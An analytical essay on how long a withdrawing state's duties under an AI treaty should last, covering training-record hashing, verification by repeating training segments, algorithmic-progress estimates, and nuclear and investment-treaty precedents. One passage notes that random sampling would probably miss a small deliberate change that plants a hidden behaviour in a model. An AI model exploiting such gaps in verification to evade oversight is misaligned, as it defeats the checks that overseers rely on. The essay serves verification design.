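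Nobody can reconstruct a deleted file from its hash, because an enormous number of possible terabyte-sized files would give the same 32 bytes. If W erases a saved version, the remaining parties can prove only that W once submitted a hash for it and now cannot or will not produce the file.

A hash also doesn't prove that a record is true, since W could lodge the hash of an invented log. W should therefore lodge hashes while training is under way and inspectors are on site to compare the log with what they see. It should also use two different hash methods, because a method can fail over time. In 2017, researchers made two different documents with the same hash under SHA-1, once a standard method.

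Depositing full copies would preserve the records even if W deleted its own, but anyone who stole the code, data and saved versions could rebuild the model, which would defeat a ban on publishing it. W could safely deposit full copies of its chip inventories and logs, which contain no model. It could encrypt the saved versions and split the key with a neutral panel, so that neither could open them alone. W could still refuse to help after it left, but it could not alter the copies or claim to have lost them.

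### Checking a training run by repeating parts of it

The saved versions are useful because verifiers can repeat the training between them. Shavit (2023) explained in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that verifiers could not simply repeat the whole run, because it would take as much computation as the original and the developer would probably refuse to hand over its data and weights. Shavit instead adapted proof of learning, a method researchers had designed to settle disputes over who owned a model. Verifiers pick a saved version, train it on the recorded data for a short stretch, and compare the result with the next saved version.

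Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, treated this repetition as the definitive test of a suspicious segment, but considered it practical for only a few segments. They used tests that needed less computation to look for signs of faking, such as unusual jumps in the model's error. They also assumed the developer would give the verifier the complete record, and left the question of how to protect the developer's secrets to later work.

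Two honest runs of the same training can give different results. Computers round almost every calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total, and different chips add in different orders. Verifiers who allow for these differences also leave room for cheating. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes research showing that a developer could fake records that passed the proof-of-learning check for less than the cost of honest training.

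Recent projects have tried to make training exactly repeatable. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 billion weights that the company Gensyn trained on 48 H100s in about a month. The training software fixes the order of every sum, and Gensyn published a hash for each step and a saved version of the model every 100 steps, so anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same numbers. The method made training about five times as expensive as usual.

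Exact repetition adds less overhead if verifiers use the same kind of chip and software as the developer. Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights and found no differences. Making the 7-billion-weight model repeatable added 13% to 50% to the training time, depending on the length of the texts, and sealing the records added less than 1%. However, they were adapting finished models by training small add-on parts, which takes much less computing than training from scratch.

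In one test, the record of a 100-step training run contained three planted falsehoods, and a checker examined ten steps chosen at random. It caught a step where the recorded size of the change to the weights was zero but the actual size was 0.085. Checking the ten steps took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the whole training run, because the checker had to repeat earlier steps to reach them.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a system that checks training as it happens. It takes a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and repeats a random 1% of the updates. On models with up to 2 billion weights, it added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory used. But the practical version runs a program on the developer's own machines and assumes that the developer cannot tamper with it. That assumption may be reasonable for a university laboratory,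 but W could have its intelligence service try to tamper with the program.

Many current models also learn by reinforcement, in which they generate answers and train on the ones that score well. Verifiers then have to reproduce the answers as well as the training. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software that makes this kind of training fully repeatable, and treats exact repetition as a solvable engineering problem.

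### What a check of W's model would cost

None of these tests reached the size of W's covered model, which needed roughly 100 times as much computation as Gensyn's. But if W saved a version every 100 steps, each segment would be 1/2,700 of the run, and sixteen H100s, the most that anyone may own unmonitored under the 2025 draft, could repeat one in about eight hours. If W saved a version only every 1,000 steps, repeating a segment would take more than three days, so saving more often is well worth the cost of the extra storage.

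Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for the number of segments to check. If W invented a share *s* of the segments and verifiers repeat *k* segments chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one invented segment is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. If W invented 5% of the segments, verifiers would need to repeat 59 for a 95% chance of catching one, which would take the 16 chips about 20 days. W must not know which segments the verifiers will choose until it has lodged all the hashes.

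If W tampered with only one segment, for example to train the model on a few texts that plant a hidden behaviour, repeating 59 of the 2,700 segments would have only about a 2% chance of finding the change. Sampling is therefore a good way to show that W did not fabricate much of the record, but it would probably miss a small, deliberate change.

Verifiers would also need somewhere to do the work. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that partial repetition can check almost every property of a training run, including the model's design and data, but requires a data centre that both sides trust. The agreement should set one up before any state withdraws. The centre should also keep some chips of W's type and a copy of W's software, since both may be hard to find by 2034. Gensyn's method avoids this problem because it works across different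 kinds of chip, but it would add to W's costs during the original training.

W could also prove that its records are correct without showing them to anyone, by using a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that cover every training step, and others that need less computation but show only that a saved version of the model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose. Liu and Sharma consider proofs of every step usually too slow to be practical. One system they cite takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights, and W's model has 6,500 times as many.

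All of these methods check the runs that W recorded. If W secretly trained a second model and kept no records, repeating the first model's training would reveal nothing about the second. Compute logs might show unexplained chip use. Chips could also save occasional snapshots of their memory, or hashes of those snapshots, which would make it harder for W to leave a run out of its records. In 2025, Scher and Thiergart estimated that this was one to five years away.

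### How long the law already requires records

Several existing rules set retention periods. They indicate what developers and governments already accept, although none was written for a state leaving a treaty.

| Rule | What to keep | Period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models from developers outside the EU | A copy of the technical documentation, held by a representative in the EU | 10 years after the model goes on the market |
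| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Earlier versions of the model's documentation | 10 years after the model goes on the market |
| New York's RAISE Act | Information that a developer removed from its published safety documents | 5 years |
| The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement | Accounting and operating records for nuclear material | At least 5 years |

The EU retention periods are the longest, but they apply to descriptions of a model, so a developer can comply without keeping any saved versions of the model or logs of which chips ran. The code of practice is also voluntary.

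In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, the five-year record-keeping rule covers only what developers black out of their published documents, for instance to protect trade secrets. The version first passed, which the legislature later replaced, would have made developers keep their safety test results for as long as a model was in use plus five years, according to *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a summary by the law firm Hunton. The amended law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, 200 times as much as W's.

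The nuclear rule is the best precedent because it covers the daily operating records that inspectors use. But a safeguards agreement of this type lasts only as long as the state belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the duty to keep records ends if the state leaves. W's own law on retention would stay in force after its exit, but W could repeal it. An AI agreement would need a survival clause to keep W bound under international law after it withdraws.

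### Iran: recordings that inspectors could not see

Iran's nuclear programme shows the risk of letting the inspected state hold the only copy of the records. Under a 2015 deal with six world powers, the IAEA monitored the workshops that made Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began to abandon its commitments a year later and stopped carrying them out altogether on 23 February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

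At first, Iran let the IAEA's cameras keep recording, but it stored the recordings itself and did not let inspectors see them. In June 2022 it removed all the monitoring equipment the agency had installed under the deal. The agency says that it thereby lost "continuity of knowledge", meaning an unbroken record, of Iran's production and stock of centrifuges, and that it will not be able to restore it. Inspectors can count the centrifuges they find, but they do not know how many others Iran made during the gap.

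The IAEA knew much more about Iran's uranium. Its inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants under Iran's safeguards agreement, which was separate from the 2015 deal. They were at the Fordow plant on 10 June 2025, three days before Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The IAEA used these visits, Iran's declarations and the plants' past operating records to estimate that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of that.

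A year later, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) repeated the June 2025 estimate, but the agency could not say how much uranium Iran still had or where it was. It could give no current figure for centrifuges because it had not had access to the workshops since February 2021. In November 2026 inspectors still had not returned to the bombed sites, and the agency was increasingly worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it had never inspected, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran replied that it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats.

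Like the uranium estimate, W's chip inventory would go out of date. If verifiers checked it on 31 December 2030, it would remain good evidence of what W had that day, but not of what W bought or moved later. The centrifuge recordings suggest that W's equipment should send encrypted copies of logs and camera footage to a vault abroad as it makes them. A hostile government could still withhold its part of the key, but it could not destroy the copies, and a later government could release them.

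### South Africa: a finished programme

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It admitted having built the weapons only in 1993, after destroying the design documents. But it had kept the operating records of the plant that enriched the uranium. IAEA inspectors used these records to calculate how much weapons-grade uranium the plant could have produced, and found the total consistent with what South Africa had declared.

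The old records worked well because South Africa wanted the inspectors to believe it. It let them visit sites and question staff, and the total was no longer changing because the plant had already closed. W would have no such reason to help in 2031. But if a new government brought W back into the agreement in 2036, its position would be much like South Africa's, and verifiers could use the records to reconstruct what W had trained. The strongest argument for making this duty survive withdrawal is that verifiers could do this only if W had kept the files during the years when it had least reason to.

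### Who may see a former party's data

W will want promises in return, since the remaining parties will hold data about its chips and models long after it has lost its vote. The dispute over the Open Skies Treaty shows that shared data can cause trouble when a state leaves. The treaty, signed in 1992, lets its parties fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020), the two states involved in a flight receive the images, and any other party can buy copies.

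The United States announced its withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty in May 2020 and left on 22 November. It lost its right to the images taken under the treaty, but many of its allies remained members. Russia feared that they would keep photographing Russian territory and pass the images to Washington, while Russia could no longer fly over the United States. Russia's deputy foreign minister said that the allies would face "a conflict of obligations" (Reif and Bugos, 2020, *Russia Highlights Unresolved Open Skies Issues*).

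The Open Skies Treaty already forbade its parties to share data with outsiders. Sokov (2020), in *Open Skies Treaty Options in Case of Withdrawal*, suggested that NATO countries could reaffirm this duty, but doubted whether anyone could know what assurance Russia would believe. On 12 November 2020, Russia's foreign minister demanded written, legally binding promises not to send the data to the United States and not to close the airspace over American bases in Europe. Russia submitted a draft decision to the other parties on 11 December, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. In January 2021 it began its own withdrawal, and NATO answered that Russia had been undermining the treaty for years by applying it selectively, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia May Leave Open Skies Treaty*.

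Russia may have wanted a pretext to leave, but the parties were arguing about confidentiality after the American announcement, when any new promise looked like a concession to one side. The parties to an AI agreement should settle confidentiality when they sign it.

In the Open Skies case, a state that had stayed feared that its data would reach one that had left. An AI agreement would have to deal with this danger and its reverse. W will fear that the remaining parties will use its records to copy its methods or choose targets, and they will fear that W will exploit what it learned about their data centres as a member. The duty of secrecy should therefore bind both sides after withdrawal. It should also outlast the other surviving duties, because the secrets will still be valuable after inspections end.

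The clause should name the body that holds W's records, the questions it may open them to answer, and the people who may be present when it does. The holder should tell W each time it opens a file. The remaining parties should promise not to pass W's data to outsiders or use it for commercial or military purposes. When the retention period ends, the holder should return or destroy the encrypted copies while W's representatives watch. The holder can keep the hashes indefinitely, since they reveal nothing about W and could still be used to detect a forged record decades later.

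## How long each duty should last

A surviving duty burdens both sides every year it lasts. State W has to admit visitors or store files, and the remaining parties have to pay inspectors and keep their promises to W. The duty is worthwhile only while it gives the remaining parties information they need or prevents something they fear. Inspections and limits on the covered model can lose most of their value within a few years, while training records lose it much more slowly.

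### How long inspections stay useful

Companies that own AI chips estimate how long the chips will last so they can spread the purchase cost over that period in their accounts. In 2025 Alphabet and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, assumed their servers would last six years, Meta assumed five and a half, and CoreWeave's rival Nebius assumed four. Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five, partly because AI was developing so quickly. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that the true figure was two to three years. But the same month, CoreWeave told investors that a customer had renewed a contract for more than 10,000 H100s at a price within 5% of the original. The H100 had been on the market for about three years by then.

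Chips also break. While training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 220 failures of chips or their memory in 54 days. That works out to about 9% of the chips a year, although some may have worked again after a restart. At that rate, about 75,000 of W's 100,000 declared chips would still be running three years after its exit.

New purchases reduce the value of inspections much faster than chip failures do. If W's total computing power grows by a factor of *G* each year and all its declared chips keep working, those chips make up 1/*G*^*t* of the total after *t* years. If the total doubles every year, inspectors see half of it after one year and an eighth after three. Adding the 9% failure rate lowers the three-year figure only from 12.5% to 9.4%.

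The AI industry has been growing faster than that. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the computing power that a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and investment in computing hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year for a decade. Together, these imply that purchases of computing power grow by a factor of about 3.75 a year. If that rate held steady, the total stock would grow equally fast. This estimate is inferred from spending rather than from a count of installed chips.

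| Growth in W's computing power | Declared share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 more chips of the same speed each year | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| Total doubles each year | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Total grows 3.75 times each year | 27% | 7% | 2% |

W would probably not keep up with the industry, because the remaining parties could refuse to sell it chips. Suppose an embargo limited W to 10,000 smuggled or domestically made chips a year, and 9% of all its chips failed each year. After five years, the chips it had declared would still provide about 60% of its computing power. Inspections could then be worth continuing for five years, and wear would matter more than purchases.

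The absolute number of unmonitored chips also matters. Scher and colleagues argue that this number, rather than the chips' share of the total, determines the danger from chips that already exist when an agreement starts. By that standard, inspections stop preventing small runs almost at once. W needs only 1,600 undeclared chips to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 18 days, and if it can buy 100,000 a year, it will have 1,600 within a week. But a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would keep 100,000 chips busy for about a month, so inspections can delay the largest runs for about a year if W can buy chips freely, and for longer if it cannot.

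The old chips also become more dangerous as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2034 will produce a model that would have taken about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2031. This is a reason to keep inspecting W's declared chips if they are nearly all it has, but a weaker one if W has several times as many elsewhere, because it can train the same model there.

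### How fast a trained model loses importance

If algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of *g* each year, a model that took *C* FLOP to train will take *C*/*g*^*t* FLOP after *t* years. W's covered model took 5 × 10²³ FLOP, 50 times the 10²² at which monitoring starts under the 2025 draft. Progress will reduce the requirement fiftyfold in ln 50 / ln *g* years. After that, anyone with 16 H100s can legally train an equally capable model without telling the verifiers, in about 18 days at the speed assumed for W's chips, so a ban on publishing W's model prevents very little.

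The main difficulty is measuring *g*. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, began by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark is σ(*α*(*A* − *D*)), where *A* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* sets how steeply scores rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. They chose the values of *A*, *D* and *α* that best fitted 1,324 published scores. The common scale lets us compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, and see how much computation models from different dates needed to reach the same ability.

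Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a sixfold gain each year as the main result, with a range of twofold to 50-fold across families of models. At sixfold, W's model reaches the monitoring threshold after about 2.2 years. At the older threefold estimate that Scher and colleagues use, it takes 3.6 years.

Other estimates vary just as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year. The Epoch AI article, whose author had worked on several of the estimates, gives a best guess of tenfold once all kinds of training are included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. These studies have few models to work with, often have to guess how much computation a model took, and mostly miss gains from later stages of training. Developers also tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which can make progress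 look faster than it is.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists an estimate based on the falling price of running open-weight models, which anyone can download. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, the price of reaching a given score on a difficult science test fell by a factor of 3.22 a year. This estimate covers the cost of running models rather than training them, but it is close to the older figure for training.

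In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of the published training methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the six years, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and data quality may matter less for bigger models.

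| Yearly gain | Basis | Years for W's model to reach 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Patel and Han's small models | 6.2 |
| 2 times | Low end for Ho and colleagues and for Epoch AI | 5.6 |
| 3 times | Older estimate used by Scher and colleagues | 3.6 |
| 6 times | Main estimate of Ho and colleagues | 2.2 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.7 |
| 50 times | High end for Ho and colleagues and for Epoch AI | 1.0 |

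Drafters should count these years from the day W finished training the model. If that was 1 July 2029, the model was 18 months old when W left. At sixfold progress, training an equally capable model would by then take only 3.4 × 10²² FLOP, falling to 10²² FLOP in early September 2031. At threefold progress, it would fall to 10²² FLOP in January 2033. A three-year ban counted from W's exit would last until January 2034, longer than either estimate supports.

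If W has let the public use its model, other developers can distil it, which could shorten the calculated time. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training computation. At that ratio, a developer could reproduce most of the performance of W's model with 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, close to the monitoring threshold, without waiting for any progress. DistilBERT was tiny by current standards, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

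The Coalition Technical Body can also change the thresholds, which complicates the end date. Scher and colleagues point out that if progress is threefold a year, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring falls by two-thirds each year. If the body lowered the monitoring threshold at the same pace, W's model would always need 50 times as much computation as the threshold, and a ban set to end when the model's requirement fell to the current threshold would never end. The clause should therefore use the threshold that applied on the day W left.

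### Faster progress in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements that suggest much faster progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers' models, and *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka 2026) explains how to calculate it. A model reads a text and assigns a probability to each next word or piece of a word. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average negative natural logarithm of those probabilities, so a lower figure means better predictions.

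OpenAI measured 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The evaluator METR fitted two straight lines to the results (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

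Multiplying the sixfold estimate by seven would be a mistake, because loss also falls when a developer uses more computation. Raschka notes that he would still like to see OpenAI's chart plotted against training FLOP. Without that plot, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change came from better methods.

The acceleration may also be temporary. The online commentator gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up its basic training for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges its sample of code is small.

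Loss also misses a large part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The best score on that index rose by about 13 points a year between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. At that rate, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about 20 months of progress at the frontier, and much of it came from reinforcement learning.

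This matters for W because it keeps the weights of its covered model and can apply newer reinforcement learning methods to them. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. The later ones were more capable, and their capability rose about half as fast as that of the best open-weight models. If W's model improved at that rate, it would take about twice as long to fall a given distance behind the frontier as an unchanged model would. Ivanov doubts that the result applies to the leading companies' closed models, and it may not apply to W's model either.

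Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that outsiders have usually overestimated how much computation Anthropic uses for training. If researchers have overestimated recent models more than older ones, they have underestimated *g*. Negotiators would therefore be unwise to rely on progress continuing at threefold a year. Twofold and tenfold are both still plausible, and a ban on W's model would stay useful for 5.6 years at the twofold rate and 1.7 years at the tenfold rate.

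### How limits on research would change the calculation

All these estimates come from years in which researchers worked freely. The 2025 draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, and would allow only methods on an approved list in training runs large enough to need approval. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so verifiers could track many of them through interviews and whistleblowers.

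The cap on training might slow progress even without limits on research, because some improvements help more at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older type of model. According to Epoch AI's account, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. For models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of progress may have raised efficiency only 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year. If nobody may train above 10²⁴ FLOP, the world will miss any gains that appear only above that level.

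The size of this effect is very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes a factor of only about 2.6 in the gain between 2012 and 2023 to improvements that work equally well at every scale. If those were the only gains left, W's model would take about 45 years to reach the monitoring threshold. But that case assumes nobody invents anything else like the Transformer, and the experiments behind it used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the researchers had to extrapolate a very long way.

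Research limits would also have to cover data. The draft's list of restricted methods includes selecting and generating training data, and Patel and Han's results suggest that most of the gain in small models came from these methods. Restrictions on them will be hard to enforce, since companies collect and clean text for many ordinary purposes. Developers can also test a new data mix by training models on it and comparing the results, and AI systems may soon be able to do much of that work.

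The surviving duties would be useful for longer if the limits worked well. If the limits held progress outside W to twofold a year, the ban on publishing W's model would be useful for 5.6 years after training ended, or almost ten years if they held it to 1.5 times a year. The remaining parties would then have the most to lose if W published the model, because their own developers would be far from matching it.

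W's researchers would be free of these limits from the day W left. They could quickly improve W's training and publish their methods, which would speed up progress elsewhere. A single good idea might make a large difference. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. A clause that protects only the weights would not stop this, and a ban on publishing research would be much harder to justify to a state that has left.

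### Why records keep their value

In 2040, a log of the chips W had on 1 June 2029 will be as informative about that day as it was in 2031. Algorithmic progress may make W's model ordinary, but verifiers can still use the records to establish whether W broke the limits while it was a party.

Some checks become cheaper with time. Sixteen H100s would need about two and a half years to repeat all the training of W's covered model, so verifiers would repeat only a sample of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.3 times a year. After ten years at that rate, chips costing as much as those 16 could repeat the entire run in about 66 days. At the rate of 1.5 times a year in *From AGI to ASI*, they would need about 16 days. By repeating the entire run, the verifiers could find even a single altered segment, which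 a sample would probably miss.

This works only if someone has kept the software running and newer chips can reproduce the old results closely enough. Staff who could explain the files will also leave or forget. The evidence therefore loses some value, but only over decades, and storing it costs W very little.

The records may also be needed much later, if the remaining parties discover a secret run years after it happened or a new government in W applies to rejoin. If W had to keep the files for only three years, it could destroy them before either event. Ten years is a reasonable minimum, since EU law already requires developers to keep some of their documentation that long.

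W's training methods will probably be out of date within a few years, so keeping them secret will matter less. The layout of a data centre will remain sensitive for as long as W uses it.

### The staggered periods of the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran also set different time limits for different duties. Most of the time limits on nuclear duties ran from January 2016, when the deal took effect. Those on arms and missiles, set by the UN Security Council resolution that endorsed the deal, ran from October 2015.

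| Limit or duty | Planned length | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| UN restrictions on arms sales | 5 years | Lapsed on schedule in October 2020 |
| UN restrictions on missile activity | 8 years | Lapsed on schedule in October 2023 |
| At most 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium | 10 years | Iran renounced the limit in January 2020 |
| Enrichment to at most 3.67%, and a stock of at most 300 kilograms | 15 years | Iran exceeded both limits in July 2019 |
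| Monitoring of key centrifuge parts | 20 years | Iran stopped it in February 2021 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | Iran stopped it in February 2021 |

The American negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and wanted to keep it that way for at least ten years. Before the deal, Iran would have needed two or three months. The limit on centrifuges served that aim directly. Iran wanted the restrictions to end eventually so that it could run a civilian programme like any other member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

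Monitoring of supplies was to last longest. A secret enrichment plant needs uranium and centrifuges, so inspectors who tracked both would have a good chance of noticing if some went missing, even after Iran was free to enrich more. The same reasoning suggests that monitoring of W's supply of new chips should continue after inspections of its old ones end. The remaining parties can do much of this themselves by counting the chips their own factories sell.

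Critics of the Iran nuclear deal, including President Trump, objected that its main limits would expire and leave Iran with a large and lawful nuclear programme. Iran abandoned the limits after the United States left the deal, most of them long before they were due to expire. The monitoring of centrifuge parts, planned for 20 years, lasted about five. In September 2025 the UN sanctions returned at the request of Britain, France and Germany, a few weeks before the Security Council resolution endorsing the deal was due to expire. Iran, Russia and China rejected the return of sanctions and treated the resolution as having ended on its original date in October.

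The negotiators had sensible reasons for the different lengths, and drafters of an AI agreement can copy the approach. But each period depended on a bargain that gave Iran sanctions relief, and the longer monitoring duties did not survive its collapse. A 20-year duty in an AI agreement would be no more secure if W got nothing in return.

### Ending on a date, an event or a review

A fixed period is the easiest to apply. W knows from the start when its duty will end, and the remaining parties cannot extend it. But negotiators have to choose the length before anyone knows how fast chips and algorithms will improve. Ten years of inspections suited the INF Treaty's former missile bases, but if W's computing power doubled every year, the chips it had declared would provide only about a thousandth of that power by the tenth year. The 20 years for which the Energy Charter Treaty protects existing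 investments after a state withdraws would be even less suitable.

A duty can instead end when a set condition is met. Under Pachocki's proposal for AI companies, as Kaplan describes it, each developer would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Scher and colleagues likewise want their agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest conditions such as a several-year record of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

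Events of this kind suit parties to an agreement, who can work towards them and share the benefits. They would be a poor way to end a former party's duty, because W could be bound for decades waiting for progress in other countries' laboratories. W should be released by an event that outsiders can observe and that neither side can easily prevent or bring about.

The best candidate for the event that ends the ban on publishing the covered model is the public release of an equally capable model. Verifiers could test W's model in 2030, while W is still a party, and later compare its results with those of new public models on the same tests. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks become too easy within months or years, so the verifiers should use a range of tests, including some very hard ones, and keep part of the material secret so that developers cannot train on it. For models with public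 weights, verifiers could also measure perplexity. It should not be the only test, because it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning and because, as Mowshowitz points out, scores are hard to compare between models that divide text into pieces differently.

W could try to trigger the event by helping a foreign company train and publish an equally capable model, which would release W from its own ban. The clause could exclude models made with W's help, although that help would be hard to prove. Even with this exclusion, keeping W's weights secret would no longer protect anyone once the other model was published.

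No event works as well for inspections, and a fixed end date is simpler. W should be free to end them earlier by proving that the declared chips have fallen below, say, a tenth of its total, which takes 3.3 years if the total doubles annually and 1.7 if it grows 3.75 times a year. To prove this, W would have to reveal its other chips, because the remaining parties would have only estimates from sales and satellite images.

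The third option is a technical review, in which experts decide every year or two whether a duty is still useful. The Chemical Weapons Convention does something similar for converted plants after their tenth year. The experts can account for an unexpected jump in algorithmic progress, but W would expect its rivals to find a reason to renew the duty every time.

The Iran deal set both a date and an event for ending a further set of sanctions. They were to end after eight years, or earlier if the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. The agency had not reached that conclusion by October 2023, when the eight years were up. Britain, France, Germany and the European Union kept their sanctions anyway, because Iran had broken its commitments. A fixed date was not enough to end the sanctions once each side believed that the other had broken the deal.

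The combination is still the best choice for most duties in an AI agreement. Each duty would have a latest end date, and a neutral panel could end the duty sooner if the agreed event occurred or a review found that the duty no longer served a purpose. The panel could never extend a duty, and the original date would stand if its members disagreed, so W would know the longest it could be bound.

The duty to keep records should instead have a minimum period, and W should have to keep them longer if a dispute about them is still open or if it has applied to rejoin. Otherwise, W could delay a case until it was allowed to delete the evidence.

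### Defensible periods for each duty

The wider ban on publication covers every model above 10²² FLOP, including those that W trains after leaving. Because W can always train new models, the ban keeps its value as any single model ages. The ban's length is therefore a political choice, and three years would match the longest ordinary period for inspections.

| Duty | Defensible period | Main assumptions | What should change it |
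|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of declared data centres | 1 to 3 years after exit | W's total computing power grows by between 100,000 chips a year and 3.75 times a year | Up to 5 years if an embargo limits W to about 10,000 new chips a year; earlier end if W proves that the declared share is below a tenth |
| No publication or transfer of the covered model, with security standards | 2 to 4 years after training ended | Algorithmic progress of three to six times a year and a fixed threshold of 10²² FLOP | Up to 6 years if research limits hold progress to about twofold; earlier end when an equally capable model is public |
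| No publication of any model above 10²² FLOP | Up to 3 years after exit | New models keep appearing, so the duty has no natural end | Earlier end if a review finds the threshold obsolete |
| Cap on further training of the covered model | No longer than inspections | W has accepted the broad inspection duty | Ends when verifiers lose access to W's code and compute logs |
| Keeping training records and compute logs | 10 to 15 years after exit | Storage stays cheap, and someone maintains the software needed to read the files | Longer while a dispute or an application to rejoin is open |
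| Secrecy about W's data | No end date | The remaining parties lose little by keeping silent | W's consent to disclosure |

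## Investment treaties: do survival clauses stop states from leaving?

A duty that outlasts membership can help the remaining parties. It might persuade State W to stay, since leaving would free it from fewer obligations, or limit the harm if W leaves anyway. Arms control offers little evidence of either effect because its inspection duties end with membership. Investment treaties have a much longer record, since most contain survival clauses and states have ended hundreds of these treaties.

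Two governments sign an investment treaty to reassure companies from one country that want to build mines, factories or power stations in the other. Each promises, for example, not to seize a foreign company's property without compensation. A company that believes the host government has broken its promise can sue that government before an international tribunal without asking its own government first. Investors had brought 1,463 such cases by the end of 2025, according to the *World Investment Report 2026* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

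### What stays protected, and for how long

After a state leaves, the survival clause (investment lawyers usually call it a sunset clause) protects only investments made before the treaty ended. Indonesia's 2005 treaty with Singapore had a ten-year clause and ended on 20 June 2016. A Singaporean company that had invested in Indonesia by then could rely on the old treaty until 20 June 2026. A company that invested a month later had no treaty protection until the two countries ratified a new agreement in 2021.

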